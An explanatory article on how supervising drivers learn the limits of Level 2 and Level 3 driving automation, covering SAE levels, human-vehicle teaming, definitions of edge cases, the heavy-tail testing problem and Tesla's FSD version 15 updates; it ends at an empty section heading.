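# How Drivers Learn Where Driving Automation Needs Help: Edge Cases and Human-Vehicle Teaming

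## The supervising driver and the idea of a human-vehicle team

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the driving for a sustained period. Adaptive cruise control is a simple form that holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car in front. More capable systems on sale in 2026 also steer, change lanes, stop at traffic lights and follow a route through a city, while a person in the driver's seat remains responsible for what the car does.

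A supervising driver must detect and correct the automation's failures but does not steer continuously. The job differs from ordinary driving because the hands and feet have little to do, and from riding as a passenger because the driver must fix the software's mistakes, often within seconds. Doing it well requires some idea of where the system fails. Drivers get that idea from manuals, other owners, their own near misses and sometimes the car itself, and any of these can mislead. Software updates also change where the system fails. Even a driver who knows exactly where it fails can react too late.

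### What Level 2 and Level 3 require of the person

Most writing on the subject takes its terms from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines the levels by the roles of the person, the automation and the rest of the vehicle. A higher level means that the person has less to do, not that the car drives better.

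At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed. The driver does everything else, above all watching the road and responding to what appears on it. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces the standard's table of roles. In that table, the Level 2 driver immediately takes over the whole driving task whenever the situation requires it or the driver prefers it, and the system disengages on request.

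At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the entire driving task under set conditions, and the person may stop watching. The standard calls this person the "fallback-ready user". Before turning the system on, the user judges whether the conditions suit it. Once it is on, the user must stay receptive to a signal to resume driving and to vehicle failures that affect driving, such as a burst tyre. In an earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. If the user never responds, the 2021 edition allows for a last resort such as stopping in the lane.

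In *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, SAE calls the signal a "request to intervene", a notification that the person should promptly begin or resume driving. It is more commonly called a takeover request. The other kind of transfer is an unprompted intervention, in which the driver corrects the car or takes over without a request. Level 3 is designed for drivers to wait for the request, but a Level 2 driver who waits for one has misunderstood the job. Level 2 cars do sound warnings, but the definition of Level 2 does not guarantee one before a failure, and some failures are silent, meaning that the system neither detects nor announces them.

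Under the standard, the level applies to the feature that is switched on at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on another, and the driver has to know which. A person's role is defined by what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. ISO and SAE give the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on but still has the role of driver despite neglecting it.

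That second point keeps the classification clear, but it also means that the standard can assign a role without assurance that people can perform it. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on this difficulty, uses the example of a car that stops at 999 stop signs in a row and then drives through the thousandth. According to the essay, no ordinary supervisor would still be ready to brake. A worse system that missed every tenth sign would keep its driver alert or lead the driver to switch it off. By this argument, the Level 2 role gets harder as the automation improves, even though the role's description stays the same.

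Makers also limit where a system should operate. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed it. One of the standard's examples is a Level 3 feature for dense traffic on motorways with fully controlled access. The driver may be needed even within the ODD. For example, a maker may specify motorways, by day and by night, up to a certain speed, but a car that meets all these conditions may still encounter a scene that its software misreads. The system's limits, meaning the places where a driver must not rely on a given version of it, therefore lie partly inside the ODD, so a driver who has memorised the ODD has learned only some of them.

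### A closed lane at night

For example, suppose a car under partial automation is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway at night. Ahead, a road crew has closed its lane with a diagonal row of cones, and a patrol car is parked inside the closure. The painted lane markings continue straight between the cones to the back of the patrol car. The system has followed such markings without a fault for the past forty minutes.

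What the driver has to do falls under three heads.

- **Notice** the cones, the side to which they push traffic, the patrol car, and any vehicles in the neighbouring lane. The driver must also notice what their own car is doing about all this: whether the speed is dropping, whether the indicator has come on.
- **Predict** whether the car will slow down, change lanes or carry on along the paint, and when it would start if it were going to. The gap in the next lane needs a forecast too.
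- **Do** nothing, if the car is handling the closure properly. Otherwise brake, or check the mirror and steer across, or both, and keep driving by hand until the closure is past.

Doing nothing is sometimes the driver's correct response, because grabbing the wheel needlessly during a sound lane change is an error. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means using the system where it is competent and stepping in where it is not.

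Under conditional automation, the same car's software would have to detect that it could not handle the closure, issue a takeover request, and keep driving safely for several seconds while the person put down a book. The software would do the hardest part of noticing the problem, but the person would still have considerable work to do. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a vehicle that approaches unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." Feng points out that the glance might reflect understanding or mere compliance, and that the answer might express confidence in the vehicle, a wish to cooperate, or a real readiness to steer. Looking at a scene, understanding it and being able to take control are separate things that develop at different speeds.

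### How many people supervise

Many people now pay for driving automation that they must supervise. On 3 December 2026 Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company had 1.7 million paying customers for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its most capable driver-assistance product. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) compares the claim with Tesla's quarterly figures, which rose from 1.04 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla counts monthly subscriptions and one-off purchases but not free trials.

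All of these numbers come from Tesla, and they measure payment, which is only a weak indication of how often drivers turn the system on. Other makers also sell partial automation, so the total number of supervising drivers must be larger, but Tesla's figures don't show by how much.

The growth may matter more than the total, because a large share of the people supervising the system are fairly new to the job, or at least to this version of it. If 1.04 million customers were paying a year earlier, then at least 700,000 of the 1.74 million, or two in five, were not. Use is also spreading to new roads. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports more than 100,000 customers in nine European Union countries by October, and by early December at least twelve EU countries allowed the system. Tesla sells it there as "Tesla Assisted Driving", which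 is closer to the driver's role than the American name. ISO and SAE advise against using the term "self-driving".

### What makes two parties a team

Many researchers describe the driver and the software as a team because each does part of one task. They use the word in a technical sense that does not require a social bond or conversation between the two.

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, observe that models of human teamwork differ in nearly everything they list (leadership, trust, backup behaviour), but all involve interdependence. They give the example of a piece of music played first as a solo and then as a duet. The notes are the same, but the duet takes extra work because each player has to follow the other and play in a way the other can follow. They define interdependence as the "set of relationships used to manage dependencies", which they say must be complementary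 because one side can give only what the other is able to take. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already centred an approach to robot design on interdependence in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*.

Some of these relationships are required and some are opportunistic. If the software cannot interpret the cones in the closed lane, someone else has to steer around them, so that dependency is required. A chime half a kilometre earlier is opportunistic, as is a driver lowering the set speed on seeing a roadworks sign, because the car might get through without this help. Such small actions give the other party time, but a designer who plans only for required dependencies will leave them out.

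The other founding text is older and more demanding. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, hold that joint activity among people has four requirements. The parties enter into an agreement to work together, usually unspoken, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. They are predictable to one another. They can direct one another. And they maintain common ground, the stock of knowledge and assumptions that lets each make sense of the other's signals. The ten challenges translate this for machines. An automated team player would have to:

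- fulfil a Basic Compact
- model what its partners intend
- be predictable
- be directable
- reveal its status and intentions
- interpret its partners' signals
- negotiate goals
- plan collaboratively
- help manage attention
- keep down the cost of all this coordination

The Compact requires a party that intends to drop out to signal this to the others, a duty directly relevant to driving automation. Klein and colleagues give the example of aircraft automation that can compensate for ice building up on one wing without alerting the crew. The crew learns of the problem only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then takes over late and unprepared, with the aircraft already out of balance.

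### Observability, predictability and directability at the cones

Ten challenges are too many to apply to a situation like a closed lane. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic requirements, observability and directability, and included what the machine will do next under observability. Johnson and Vera treat that as a separate requirement, predictability. The distinction is useful for driving because a driver can see clearly what the car is doing and still not know what it will do in two seconds.

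**Observability** is how clearly one party can see the other's current status and its knowledge of the task and surroundings. At the cones, the driver needs to know whether the software has detected the closure and the patrol car. Without a display that shows this, the driver can judge only from the car's motion, which is the same whether the software has missed the patrol car or has detected it but not yet begun to brake. Johnson and Vera call the general problem "invisible incompetence". A screen that draws the patrol car helps, but it shows only that the software has detected it, not the path the car will take. Reality View, a display that Tesla introduced with version 15 of its software in November 2026, shows both the surroundings and the intended path. The model that steers the car also generates the picture, so a driver cannot use the display as an independent check on what the model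 has missed.

Observability also applies to the driver, since it helps if the car can detect whether the driver has seen the cones. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to make sure. An in-car camera that tracks the driver's eyes can partly substitute for that call. It can detect that the driver looked toward the cones but, as Feng's roadworks example shows, not how the driver interpreted them.

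**Predictability** is whether each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. A calculation with assumed figures shows why it matters so much here. At 110 km/h the car covers about 30 metres a second, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and brakes hard needs roughly 113 metres to stop. Suppose the driver first sees the patrol car at 200 metres, and the driver's own car usually starts to slow at 120 metres when it handles such situations correctly. A driver who waits to see whether it will slow this time reaches the 120-metre mark with 7 metres to spare, or about a quarter of a second.

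Steering into another lane would take less room, if one is free. Still, the example shows that a supervising driver often cannot wait for evidence that the car is failing, which the instruction to "be ready to take over" does not make clear. They have to act on a forecast based on their mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the system works and where it fails. A car that always began to slow at 180 metres would give its driver nearly two more seconds to find out that something was wrong, even if it were no better at recognising a patrol car. Smoother, later braking might please passengers but take that time away from the driver.

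Klein and colleagues point out that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable, because its behaviour changes with circumstances that its partner may not see. A system that treats cones differently depending on traffic, speed and light could handle more closures than a simpler one but be harder to supervise.

**Directability** is the ability to influence what the other party does. Level 2 offers a crude form of it, because the driver can always take back the whole task. At the cones that may well be the right choice, but it is also the most abrupt one, since the driver has to take over all the steering in the middle of a manoeuvre. Finer controls allow earlier and smaller corrections. A driver who sees a roadworks sign can lower the set speed, lengthen the gap to the vehicle in front, or request a lane change with the indicator, then watch how the car responds while there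 is plenty of road left. Klein and colleagues also discuss policies, which are bounds that a person sets on a machine's behaviour in advance. An example would be "leave any lane that has cones in it as early as possible". A car that followed this rule reliably would spare its driver the last-second judgement.

Johnson and Vera thought in 2019 that directability had received much less attention than the other two properties. They credited Tesla's Autopilot, then in its eighth version, with more of it than Google's driverless project (now Waymo), because Tesla's drivers could adjust the following distance and influence lane changes, whereas Google had designed for passive passengers. They treated the fact that Tesla's cars had been on sale for years and Waymo's had not as evidence for their view. That inference now looks weak, because Waymo went on to run a commercial taxi service by removing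 the supervising driver, which left no partnership to design. Their point about driver controls holds up better, and it applies wherever a person remains responsible. According to Teslarati, Tesla planned in late November 2026 to let drivers point at a spot in Reality View and have the car go there, mainly for parking spaces and kerbs, though the article also mentions construction zones. This could avoid many takeovers at walking pace, but nobody should be pointing at a screen at 110 km/h.

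### Whether "team" is the right word

The strongest reason to doubt the word "team" comes from the researchers who did most to spread it. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no form of automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the Basic Compact, whose parties accept a joint goal, sometimes give up a shorter-term aim for its sake, and warn the others before dropping out. A car has no aims to give up. Its software can issue a warning when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, but in a silent failure none does. In the Compact's terms, the car on course for the patrol car has left the team without warning, though it had never made a commitment to the team. Automation has changed enormously since 2004, and cars may get better at warning drivers. It is harder to see what improvement would make a car's planned path a commitment to the driver.

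Under partial automation, the duty to drive safely falls on the human side (a later section covers how the law divides it). A more sophisticated car does not by itself change this. The operating arrangement determines who performs the driving task and who serves as the fallback, and Feng notes that flexible reasoning by the vehicle's software does not. Teammates ordinarily share blame as well as work, so the word "team" can mislead drivers about the most important term of the arrangement by suggesting that the car carries half the responsibility.

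The word might also encourage too much trust. Johnson and Vera repeat the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people who see a machine perform a task credit it with the competence a person would need to perform it. A human teammate who steered faultlessly for forty minutes would certainly know what a traffic cone was, but an automated system that did the same might not. Johnson and Vera cite the boast that Google's early test cars had driven more than a million miles with 16 accidents, none of them the car's fault. The boast omitted the safety drivers, who had taken control fairly often, so readers credited the cars alone with a record that the drivers had helped achieve. Any safety figure for supervised driving today needs the same caution, because drivers catch some of the automation's failures before they cause crashes.

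Calling the driver and car a team might make drivers rely on the car more than they otherwise would. This is a separate, empirical question, and the case for it rests mostly on plausibility. Feng considers a related possibility, that drivers who gain confidence in a car through its useful advice might also come to rely on its driving, but treats this as something to investigate, not an established effect.

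The reply to all three objections is that the requirements do not depend on the word "team". They follow from the fact that two parties control one car and each lacks something the other has. Even if the driver is called an operator and the software a tool, the driver at the cones still needs to see what the software has detected, predict what it will do, and change its course in time. This reply seems right for observability, predictability and directability, but it does not justify all ten requirements on the list. Goal negotiation, for instance, is of little use in the two hundred metres before a patrol car, and the objectors specifically deny that a car can join the Basic Compact. The idea of a team is best treated as a designer's tool for finding missing signals and controls. Drivers don't need the idea, but they do need to be told that the car will not always warn them when it has gone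 wrong.

Keeping the word away from drivers may become difficult as cars begin to talk. Cui, in a 2025 dissertation at Purdue University, uses large language models (the technology behind chatbots) as the "core teaming engine" between person and vehicle. In field experiments, a model interprets a driver's spoken or written wishes and adapts the car's behaviour to them. This improves directability when there is time, but at the cones there is little, since the car travels about 90 metres during a sentence that takes three seconds to say. Speech from the car raises a different problem, because ordinary phrases can imply that the driver is free to do something else. Feng's example is "you can continue reading", which implies that the driver doesn't have to watch the road for the moment. That can be true under conditional automation, but under partial automation it is false however capable the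 car is. A fluent, friendly voice could give much the same impression without using those words.

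## What an edge case is, and for whom

Engineers and journalists often call the situations in which driving automation goes wrong "edge cases". Many of these situations are more ordinary than the term suggests, and a driver who watches only for rare, extreme events, such as a sofa falling off a lorry, will miss them.

### Competing definitions

The term "edge case" has no agreed definition. The European Union funded an online workshop on edge cases in May 2021, with 70 to 80 participants. Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues (2021) report in *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases* that the discussion showed existing definitions to be diverse and imprecise.

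The most familiar definitions of an edge case are based on rarity. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention before a car can deal with it reasonably and safely. The survey judges rarity across a whole fleet, so a situation that most drivers never meet can still be frequent enough to be a problem for the maker. "Novel" covers things that are new but may soon be common, such as electric scooters when they first appeared in traffic.

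Other definitions depend on the number of conditions involved. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a glossary that the British standards body BSI has since updated, defined an edge case as a single rare but plausible value, which would include exceptionally thick fog. It defined a "corner case" as a rare combination of two or more values. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking, each unremarkable alone. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters for drivers because a manual that lists hazards one at a time cannot cover their combinations.

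Edge cases are not the same as situations outside a system's operational design domain (ODD). Some of the system's limits lie inside the ODD, and a snowy day may fall outside it yet be ordinary in January. A maker can also move a situation out of the ODD by rewriting the specification, without changing what the car can do.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, proposes a definition based on machine learning in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He counts as an edge case anything missing or under-represented in the system's training data, however common it is on the road. For example, a damp road after rain may be an edge case if the data came only from dry days and rainy days, and so may a hi-vis vest if the data excluded roadworks.

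Koopman's definition conflicts with ordinary usage. The business newsletter Tech Brew reported in 2026 that robotaxis' trouble with school buses often doesn't count as an edge case because school buses are relatively common, but it does under Koopman's definition. He also holds that any mistake by an automated vehicle, unless caused by an equipment defect, shows that the vehicle has met an edge case. This stops companies from dismissing failures as freak events, but it makes the term nearly circular. Drivers also can't inspect the training data.

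The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) starts instead from hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. They occur when a "triggering condition" on the road activates a weakness in the system, called a functional insufficiency. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The system's poor perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that produced the mistake are the triggering condition.

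The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. *What is SOTIF*, an explainer from the engineering software company Ansys, sets out the four resulting areas. The area of concern contains the unknown hazardous scenarios, which could cause harm and which developers have not identified. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the standard's aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of encountering unknown unsafe ones.

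"Known" here means known to the developer. An owner may never have heard of a weakness that the developer documented years ago, or may have learned to distrust the system on a bend that the developer knows nothing about. ISO calls a user's proper understanding of the system's limitations "essential to ensure safety", so it isn't enough for the developer alone to know about a scenario.

Whether low sun shining into a camera counts as an edge case depends on the definition. Rahmani and colleagues list glare among the conditions that cameras handle poorly. It isn't rare, since anyone who commutes east on clear mornings meets it, and it isn't a combination of conditions. Whether it falls outside the ODD depends on how the manufacturer defined the ODD. Glare could be common in the training data and still cause failures, because the camera records little that the software can use. Under ISO 21448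 it would be hazardous but known. The definition in DIN SAE SPEC 91381, quoted by Kalisvaart and colleagues, fits glare better because it requires only that an extreme value, or the mere presence, of some parameter challenges the system's capabilities. Even under that definition, glare may be an edge case for some cars and not others, since what defeats one type of sensor may not affect another.

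The label "edge case" makes no difference to a driver deciding whether to intervene, and "limit" is the more useful word. Rarity still matters because it affects whether the driver can learn the limit by encountering it.

### Hard for the machine, easy for the person

The situations drivers find difficult are a poor guide to where the automation will fail. People naturally judge a machine's difficulties by their own, so a supervising driver may relax on a straight, dry road and become alert in heavy traffic or at night.

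Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which people wear to be easy to see, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows another system missing a person who stood next to a light pole. Context also causes trouble. A driver should stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed post, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, but if a road worker is holding the sign on a pole, the driver should wait until the worker turns it round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, and most drivers would tell them apart without noticing that there was anything to work out.

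Ed Olson, who heads the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education can reason through situations they have never seen. He and others expect newer models to get better at this. Koopman is more sceptical and considers machine learning "uneven at best at faking common sense". If Olson is right, the obvious mismatches will probably disappear first, and the remaining failures might be even harder for a driver to guess.

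Track tests in China, reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), give more systematic evidence. The research started from two crashes in 2022 of cars under partial automation. One car took a curved motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing. Its steering assistance switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before impact, and the driver braked only in the last three-quarters of a second. The other crash closely resembled the closed-lane case described earlier. At 11 pm, on a straight, well-lit expressway, the car approached temporary roadworks marked by cones, signs and a work vehicle with tail lights. The car gave no warning, and the driver took control seven metres from the work vehicle.

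The researchers then took two Level 2 cars from different makers to a closed track in Chengdu. Both had cameras and radar but no lidar (a laser scanner). Each car drove three times towards each of eight arrangements of stationary objects, with an experienced driver ready to swerve.

| Object ahead | Speed | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 60 km/h | Warned and stopped | No response |
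| Overturned car | 60 km/h | No response | No response |
| Stationary pedestrian, crossing | 60 km/h | Warned, did not slow | No response |
| Stationary pedestrian, along the road | 60 km/h | Warned, did not slow | Warned, did not slow |
| Stationary car and pedestrian | 60 km/h | Warned and stopped | Warned and stopped |
| Stationary car and pedestrian | 100 km/h | Warned and slowed, did not stop | No response |
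| Traffic cone | 60 km/h | No response | No response |
| Cardboard box | 60 km/h | No response | No response |

An attentive driver would easily see an overturned car on a test track, but Li and colleagues suggest that the systems may never have been trained on one. In separate tests, Vehicle B failed to respond to a stationary car and to a crossing pedestrian, but it stopped 2.3 metres short when a car and a pedestrian stood together. An owner who saw it stop would reasonably but wrongly conclude that it could handle either one alone. Each arrangement was run only three times, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

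The curve tests are less one-sided, because some of the curves would be hard for people too. Both cars drifted out of their lane on a bend of 250 metres' radius at 120 km/h. The sideways acceleration on that bend works out at about 0.45 g, and a sensible driver would have slowed down. A 500-metre bend at the same speed produces half that acceleration, which most drivers could manage. Vehicle B stayed in its lane on that bend, but Vehicle A left it almost immediately. At 110 km/h Vehicle A came within 8 centimetres of the line. It had no trouble at 90 km/h, so a driver who had tried the bend at that speed would have learned very little about how the car would handle it at 120.

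Neither car issued a takeover request in any of the tests. The lane-departure warnings came between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds before the car crossed the line, and the lane-keeping function switched off at the same moment. A driver who waited for the warning would have had almost no time to react.

Two cars without lidar cannot represent everything on sale in 2026, and newer systems may well detect cones. The protocol also had the driver take over once a collision was two seconds away or less, so "no response" doesn't rule out emergency braking at the last moment. That instruction is also a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' best-known figure, that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over before an obstacle. The figure adds a reaction time of 2.72 seconds from earlier research to the 1.40 seconds that remained, on average, when the test drivers took over. Because the instructions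 largely determined when they took over, the 1.40 seconds can't be read as a limit of human ability. Even with these limitations, drivers still can't find the system's limits by asking what they would find hard themselves.

Conditions that are hard for the driver can also be easy for the car. Radar measures distance and speed reliably in bad weather, and lidar measures shapes as well in the dark as in daylight. A driver who takes over from a car with these sensors whenever visibility is poor may judge the distance to the vehicle in front less accurately than the car would. Drivers who rely on how hard they find the conditions will therefore intervene needlessly at times, as well as miss interventions that are needed, although the missed ones are usually far more dangerous.

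### The heavy tail

If drivers can't deduce the limits from their own difficulties, learning them one by one may not work either. Koopman's heavy-tail argument suggests that this approach may fail even for engineers with a test fleet. A distribution has a heavy tail when it contains a huge number of events that are each very unlikely but together happen too often to ignore.

His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) describes a hypothetical automated car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and whose developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the testers will meet each type about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, they will meet only about 1% of them. Fixing all of those would raise the average distance between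 surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. The paper therefore warns that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make such a car acceptably safe.

The same arithmetic applies to an individual driver. The figures below describe two invented systems, used by someone who drives 12,000 miles (about 19,000 km) a year. Within each system, all types of failure are equally common and occur at random.

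| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of failure | 50 | 5,000 |
| Average distance between failures of one type | 100,000 miles | 10 million miles |
| Average distance between failures of any type | 2,000 miles | 2,000 miles |
| Failures removed by fixing 40 types | 80% | 0.8% |
| Distance between failures after the fixes | 10,000 miles | 2,016 miles |
| Surprises for the driver in a year, before any fixes | 6 | 6 |
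| Chance that six surprises include a repeated type | 27% | 0.3% |
| Share of types met after five years | 45% | 0.6% |

To the driver, the two systems are equally unreliable and, for the first year, almost indistinguishable. The most likely result in both is six surprises of six different types. After five years, if the software hasn't changed (in practice it will), nearly half of System A's failures will be of a type the driver has met before, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of System B's. The driver of System B may remember all thirty past surprises perfectly and be no better prepared for the next one.

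This applies to learning failures one by one. Someone who has seen a car miss a cone and then a cardboard box may form a broader rule, such as "don't trust it with small things lying in the road", and be ready for a loose tyre. If System B's 5,000 types fall into a few dozen families that a person can recognise, experience becomes useful again. Vehicle B's behaviour in Chengdu suggests that the families may not match human categories. A broad, pessimistic rule is safer than a precise one, but it leads the driver to intervene needlessly more often.

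Real failures also vary in how common they are. A commuter may pass the same faded lane marking 400 times a year and will soon learn what the car does there. So experience can teach drivers the common failures on familiar roads quite well but leave them unprepared for rare ones.

It is uncertain how heavy the tail is, and Koopman's own slide on the subject has a question mark. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, supports him by pointing to the number of possible combinations. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, and fixing one rare problem need not fix the others. The post also concedes that a real tail must stop somewhere. More hopefully, one improvement in a system's general understanding could remove thousands of types of rare problem at once, which is roughly what Olson is counting on. The table assumes that every fix works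 and removes exactly one type, but reality could be better or worse. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses.

Developers have one great advantage over drivers, which is that they can learn from a whole fleet. A million cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year would together meet each of System B's failure types about 1,200 times a year. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, note that copies of a system share identical software defects, so a failure that surprises one driver is also evidence about every other car with the same version. The developer still has to find those 1,200 failures among 12 billion miles of mostly uneventful driving.

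### How developers look for edge cases

Kalisvaart and colleagues describe two main approaches, observing cars on the road and deducing possible edge cases by analysis.

The observers need a filter. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data from its fleet was helpful, and the company built a machine-learning tool to pick that part out. Rahmani and colleagues describe several ways to do the picking. In one, developers train a model to compress and rebuild images of ordinary roads, then flag any image that it rebuilds badly. In another, they look for scenes in which the perception software has low confidence. (Some of these methods can also run in the car as it drives, the subject of a later section.)

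Both filters can miss edge cases, and no filter can find one that the fleet has never recorded. The survey calls the assumption that a model rebuilds unusual scenes badly "unproven". Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for. If a system confidently mistook a person in yellow for a road sign, a confidence filter would miss the error.

Experts using deduction list factors that could cause trouble, drawing on traffic rules, crash causes or the known weaknesses of a sensor. They describe these factors in a formal vocabulary, combine them, and keep the combinations that seem plausible and serious. This method needs little data and can anticipate situations that no car has encountered, but experts may overlook real hazards and invent what the survey calls "imaginary edge cases".

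One of the survey's own examples is close to imaginary. It combines heavy rain, a curve with a radius of 100 metres or less, and a speed of at least 100 km/h. Rounding that curve would take a sideways acceleration of nearly 0.8 g, which is probably more than ordinary tyres could hold on a wet road, whether a person or the automation was driving.

Simulation lets developers try such combinations cheaply. In 2018 Koopman objected that simulators and test tracks cover only situations somebody has thought of. Search algorithms now partly address this problem by altering the traffic in a simulation until the automated car fails, so nobody has to imagine the exact scene. But they still work within a simulated world that somebody designed, and they can produce road users who behave more aggressively than real ones would.

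Crash records tie the search for edge cases more closely to real events. A German project, V&V Methods, has analysed more than 12,000 accidents from a national database to identify the factors behind them. But as the EU workshop noted, people caused most of the accidents in such databases, and automated cars may have different edge cases. The records mainly show where human drivers fail, so they would give an engineer little reason to check whether an automated car can detect a cardboard box.

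## Why edge cases keep changing

When developers find an edge case, they usually retrain the software to handle it, which slightly changes the system's limits, so a driver's knowledge of where the system fails goes out of date. The limits also depend on the car's computer, the state of the road, small differences between one pass along a road and the next, and where the driver chooses to use the system.

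### New software

Tesla started releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to a first group of American owners on 21 November 2026 and planned a wide release for December. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the company described it as an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. The network uses the same learned numbers in every situation, so training it to avoid potholes can also change how it responds to a shadow or a faded line. This may cause a regression, a situation that the earlier version handled but the later one does not.

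Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the full release notes, which list many improvements and no regressions. Even the listed improvements are hard for a driver to use.

| What the notes list as improved | What a driver still can't infer |
|---|---|
| Detection of small animals, road debris and chains | How small, at what speed, and whether the car brakes or steers around them |
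| Avoidance of deep standing water | How deep the water must be, and whether this works at night |
| Speed handling in bad weather | Whether the car now drives faster or slower in rain |
| The "critical intervention rate" | Which situations still need the driver, and whether any of them are new |

The notes don't mention traffic cones or vehicles stopped in the lane, so a driver can't tell whether the car now brakes earlier or later for a parked patrol car.

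Some information missing from the notes came out on X. When an owner complained there about last-second lane changes and refusals to use carpool lanes, Elon Musk replied that version 15 should fix both. The car's behaviour can also change between updates. Version 15 slows for speed cameras, but if the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. Someone who borrows the car may find that it slows for other cameras but not that one.

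Tesla's headline claim is a 25-fold improvement, but it has given three different accounts of what improved. In its announcement, Tesla promised "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, it credited a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images, with improving the critical intervention rate by the same factor. Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, wrote that version 15 was "25x safer than v14 across the fleet". A car could need 25 times fewer interventions without crashing 25 times less often, because drivers were already preventing many of the crashes. Tesla hasn't said how it defines a critical intervention, and the 25-fold claim remains unverified.

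Duan added that the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and shows only over millions of miles. That is plausible, but it means owners can't check the claim themselves. Tesla's safety report of October 2026 gives one major collision per 6 million miles with the system on, over a year when customers did not yet have version 15. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 500 years to cover that distance. After about 18 hours with the new version, the reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) sensibly declined to judge its driving until he had covered a few hundred miles. That distance might be enough to reveal a clumsy new behavior, but not to confirm a 25-fold change in how often a rare event happens.

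Former Tesla employees told Reuters that, before the company launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, some driving behaviours improved with each update and others worsened. For the investigation, Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy (2026) interviewed nine people who had labelled training videos for Tesla and one former engineer. Two large screens in the company's Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions. One former employee said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement.

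These accounts come from a few people and describe versions now well over a year old, and Tesla didn't respond to Reuters's detailed questions. The figure on the screens also depends on where people were driving, so a dip doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. But the interviews suggest why progress might be uneven. Four of the employees said that managers often started projects in reaction to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut the system down. A driver who hadn't seen the video would have no reason to expect a change in how the car handles sunlight.

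### One product name, different computers

Two Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can have different limits. Tesla is releasing version 15 to cars with its fourth-generation computer, AI4. Older cars with the third-generation computer run a reduced version called "v14.3 Lite", and at the November launch Tesla hadn't said whether they would get version 15.

Musk told shareholders in December that the older computer has about an eighth of AI4's effective memory bandwidth, according to Teslarati. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data, including the network's learned numbers. The car has to run through those numbers many times a second, so bandwidth limits how large a network it can use. Musk said Tesla had intended only a threefold difference and blamed a hardware bug in a part of the chip that another company had designed.

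Musk has also said that version 15's network has roughly ten times as many learned numbers as the one it replaces, although Tesla has not published the count, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. If both of Musk's figures are right, the older computer would need a much smaller network, which could fail in places where the large one doesn't. The owner of an older car therefore learns little about their own car from a video of version 15 handling a roundabout. Moving from a new Tesla to an older one, such as a rental, is like reversing a software update, but without release notes to describe the changes.

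### The same road, a different result

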